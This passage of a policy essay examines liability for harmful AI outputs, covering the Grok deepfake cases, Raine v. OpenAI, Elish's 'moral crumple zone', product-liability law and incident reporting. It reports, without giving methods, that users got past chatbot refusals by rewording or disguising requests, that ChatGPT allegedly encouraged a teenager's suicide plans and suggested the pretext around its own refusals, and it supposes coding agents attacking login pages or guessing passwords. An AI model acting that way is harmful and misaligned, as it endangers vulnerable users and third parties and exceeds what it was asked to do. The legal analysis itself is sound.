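The regulators' cases depend little on what users intended. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) concerns X's duties to assess the risk of illegal content and take proportionate steps against it. A company can't defend itself by saying that users asked for the content, because the duties require it to prepare for users who do. In October Ofcom dropped the child-protection duties from the case, without making findings on them, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom can fine X up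 to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a similar inquiry. Vergnolle points out that none of X's three annual risk reports under the Act assessed Grok, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

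In Asato's case, the company argues that it did not breach data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It also argues that reasonable people would recognise the remaining images as fictitious. Asato replies that the company can't be a neutral bystander because it built the model and published the results from an account it controls. The company presumably did not determine what users wrote in their prompts, but the claim also concerns how Grok was designed and trained.

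Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, alleges that several accounts asked Grok for explicit images and that Grok posted them, including one that removed her hijab. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she also alleges that X responded to her reports by hiding the images from her while everyone else could still see them. If that is right, the users' responsibility for the requests doesn't extend to how X handled her reports.

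Virginia and Oregon accuse SpaceX of telling consumers that it protected them when it didn't. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* that Oregon's attorney general said the company "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". These were the first suits by US states over Grok's sexual deepfakes. Earlier in the year, 35 attorneys general had written to xAI asking how it would stop Grok from making such images and act against the users who had made them. The Washington State Attorney General's Office, which signed the letter, apparently considered both the company and those users accountable.

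### xAI's lawsuit against a user

On 14 July xAI sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the lawsuit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over its own system's output. xAI is seeking damages and a permanent ban. It alleges that Harwood opened accounts under false identities and kept rewording prompts after Grok refused them.

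If xAI can prove this, it is an unusually clear case of misuse. But the same facts suggest that rewording requests was enough to get past the safeguards, and that xAI let Harwood continue after a long run of refusals. Harwood could be guilty even if the filter was weak, and xAI needs to establish only Harwood's guilt in its complaint.

xAI also cited its record for 2026: 52,222 suspended accounts, 73,604 reports to the child-protection body NCMEC and at least 244 arrests. That is roughly one arrest for every 300 reports. Arrests take time, and many reports may concern people abroad, but the gap shows how slowly the police can deal with users compared with a developer that changes its model. The totals also count only what happened to users. They don't show how many of the images Grok should have refused to make.

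### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in the spring of 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege ChatGPT isolated him from the people who loved him and encouraged his plans.

In November 2025 OpenAI answered that Raine's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* reports that the company cited its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's lawyers said the model had pointed Raine to support more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its warnings. OpenAI also said the family had quoted selected parts of the chats, and it gave the court the full transcripts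 under seal.

Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI had "abjectly" ignored the most damaging facts and was trying to blame everyone else, according to Newser's *Parents Suing Over Teen's Suicide* (2025). The family blames OpenAI for releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. In their complaint, they allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and Raine mentioned it 213 times, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages without ending a conversation. They also allege that ChatGPT suggested the pretext Raine used to get past its refusals.

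OpenAI is using "misuse" in a legal sense that includes breaking its terms, which is much broader than deliberately seeking an unsafe output for a bad purpose. A rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm exists to protect the people most likely to break it. If breaking it shifted responsibility to the user, OpenAI could never be at fault for failing to protect them. OpenAI's argument about disguised intentions is stronger, because a model can't respond to a danger the user has concealed. If the family's count is right, though, the flags suggest that OpenAI's own systems had detected the danger.

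No court appears to have ruled on the misuse defence yet. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In an earlier case against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, a judge let most of a family's claims over a death proceed and rejected the argument that free speech law protected the chatbot's output. The judge did not decide who had caused the death.

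OpenAI makes a different argument when the user harmed somebody else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Here too, accountability depends heavily on what the conversations contained and how OpenAI's monitors interpreted them.

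Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI deceived the public, and parents especially, by saying its products were safe when they weren't. This charge partly avoids the dispute about cause. If a company promised that its safeguards protected children, a state can argue that the promise was false whether the child sought the harmful reply or came across it by accident.

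The states also complain that some guardrails are easy to get around. In *Raine*, OpenAI treats getting around a guardrail as evidence against the user, while the states treat it as evidence against OpenAI. It is reasonable to weigh these arguments by how much effort the user needed, because a pretext that works on the first try is stronger evidence of a problem with the product than one that works on the fortieth.

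### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this person protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it, so the operators thought it was shut. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which automation had given them little chance to practise. In both cases, the design of the system led people to make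 mistakes, and they got much of the blame.

Users of AI services often have more control than this. The people who asked Grok to undress strangers chose to do so, and no confusing display misled them. The idea fits better when the harmful part of the output came from a source the user couldn't see.

| Case | What the user controlled | What the company controlled | Does the idea fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
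| A user asks Grok to undress a stranger | The request and the victim | Whether Grok complied and published | No |
| A web developer's coding agent attacks a login page | A harmless request | The agent's training and limits | Yes |
| A shop owner approves a script called "prices.py" | One click | What the approval message explained | Mostly |
| A company rewrites a user's prompt to be more explicit | The original request | The added details | Only for the added details |

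The shop owner is closest to Elish's pilots, because clicking puts the owner on record as being in charge but gives them no real control. A company that adds an approval button mainly to point to the user's consent is deliberately creating a crumple zone.

An operator can end up in the same position. If a small tutoring company loses its API access because the developer's model gave unsafe answers, it takes the blame for a product it couldn't inspect. But if the company's own instructions caused the answers, it had the control that the people in Elish's examples lacked.

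Elish's argument is about people who take blame they don't deserve, so it doesn't fit the Grok users. That doesn't make X's statement a complete answer, because a company can also draw attention away from its own part by blaming people who do deserve it.

### Liability law and proposals

In most US states, a product has a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. Those risks include foreseeable misuse, so a manufacturer can't always escape liability by showing that a customer misused the product. Courts haven't settled whether a chatbot is a product for this purpose.

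Even when a company loses a lawsuit, it can owe less if the user shares the fault. California generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for emotional distress. Suppose a jury awards the victim of a deepfake $1 million for distress and assigns 70% of the fault to the user who requested it and 30% to a negligent developer. The developer would pay $300,000, and the victim would have to collect the other $700,000 from the user, who may be penniless or anonymous.

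Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, a company can't reduce its liability to the victim because a third party's act contributed to the damage, though it can if the victim was at fault. A company would therefore gain less from blaming the user in a claim like Asato's, where the user is a third party, than in one like the Raines', where the user is the victim. But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage, such as physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A business that substantially modifies a product can count as its manufacturer, and this might include an operator that heavily fine-tunes a model.

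Other laws target one party. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish someone's intimate images without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. That law is easy to apply to a person who posts a picture, but when Grok's account posts one at a user's request, a prosecutor must first establish who published it. Minnesota instead passed a ban, effective 1 August 2026, on services that let users generate such images, and can fine the companies behind them $500,000. xAI failed to block the law in court, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*.

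A company might also try to blame the model. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system acted autonomously. Defendants can still argue that somebody else caused the harm.

The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress goes further and would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If the shop owner's agent guessed a competitor's password, the competitor could presumably sue the developer instead of the shop owner. This would place liability on the party that had control. But it would also give every developer a strong reason to argue that the user had intended the action, so attribution would become the main dispute in court. The act might not help a user whose own files were deleted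 by an agent, since that user isn't obviously a third party.

Companies also try to assign responsibility by contract, usually through terms that make users liable for outputs. In August 2026 a California judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens didn't give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, as Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports. The ruling concerned a clause about where users can sue, but a user could raise the same objection if xAI relied on another clause. Such terms also don't bind someone who never used Grok but appears in an image it generated.

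### Who has to prove the cause

In a civil case, the person who sues normally has to show that the cause they allege is more likely than not. Statistics alone are poor proof. In the invented day of chatbot traffic, users had sought 67% of the confirmed unsafe outputs. If that figure were enough, a company could win every case against a user, including the third of cases in which the user was innocent. Courts are reluctant to accept general statistics without evidence about the particular person, so the outcome usually depends on the logs.

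The parties have very different access to the records. The Raine family had their son's chats, but only OpenAI had the record of what its classifiers did with them. Asato could see pictures and perhaps the public requests beneath them, but not any rewritten prompts. A banned user may not know which conversation caused the ban.

A company that withholds its logs can protect a guilty user as well as itself. In a class action against xAI, one plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abuse images from a photo taken when she was 11. According to Deepfake Watch, the complaint says xAI sent NCMEC a single report with only the original, innocent photo attached, and didn't respond when investigators asked for the generated images and IP address data. If this is true, xAI withheld evidence that could have identified the stepfather.

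The EU directive deals with this by shifting part of the burden to the company. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut these presumptions.

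US courts have occasionally done something similar. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He couldn't say who had hurt him because he had been unconscious, so California's Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses to explain what had happened. A person harmed by an AI output often can't tell who was responsible either, but in that case the culprit may be a user the company has never met.

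A sensible rule for AI cases would require the claimant to prove the output and the harm, and the company to produce the request that led to the output. If the company kept no record, the court would presume that nobody had asked for the unsafe part, and the company couldn't reduce its liability by blaming a user. The presumption should apply only against the company, because its failure to keep a record isn't a good reason to convict or clear a user.

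The main objection is that this would push companies to keep everything, including conversations of customers who paid for zero retention. Selective retention, as with agents' logs, would limit that pressure. Disclosure is also painful for the people in the logs. OpenAI warned that its defence in *Raine* would include "difficult facts" about a dead teenager's mental health. A court can seal such material and let an independent expert read it.

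Logs from an interested party also need checking, because a developer that wants to blame a user can select excerpts as easily as a plaintiff can. The expert should therefore be able to re-run the request on the original model. A developer that has retired the model should have to explain why nobody can test its version of events.

### What incident reports should disclose

Incident reports could settle some of these questions before anyone sues, but reporting rules rarely require the facts needed to do so. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The report must include the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to say whether a user asked for what happened.

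As with reports to NCMEC, a useful report would include the request, any hidden instructions, any rewritten prompt, and the source of the harmful part. It would also include the number of earlier refusals, the safeguards that were running, and the results of any re-runs. Investigators need the exact text, but a summary that names nobody is usually enough for the public.

For an event as large as Grok's, the public would learn more from a sample than from a total. xAI could have had independent reviewers examine 1,000 of the sexualised images along with their prompts. Hypothetically, they might have found that users explicitly requested 850, that the company's rewriting made 100 others more explicit than users had asked for, and that 50 followed innocent requests. If that 5% held across all 3 million images, 150,000 would be images nobody had asked for. X's statement of 3 January did not indicate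 whether the true number was closer to 150,000 or to zero.

Reports should also separate what the company observed from what it inferred, and give a date for the next update. Anthropic had to withdraw part of its July explanation of the hacking incidents about six weeks after publishing it. If an early report wrongly names a user as the cause, that user may already have been arrested by the time a correction comes six weeks later.
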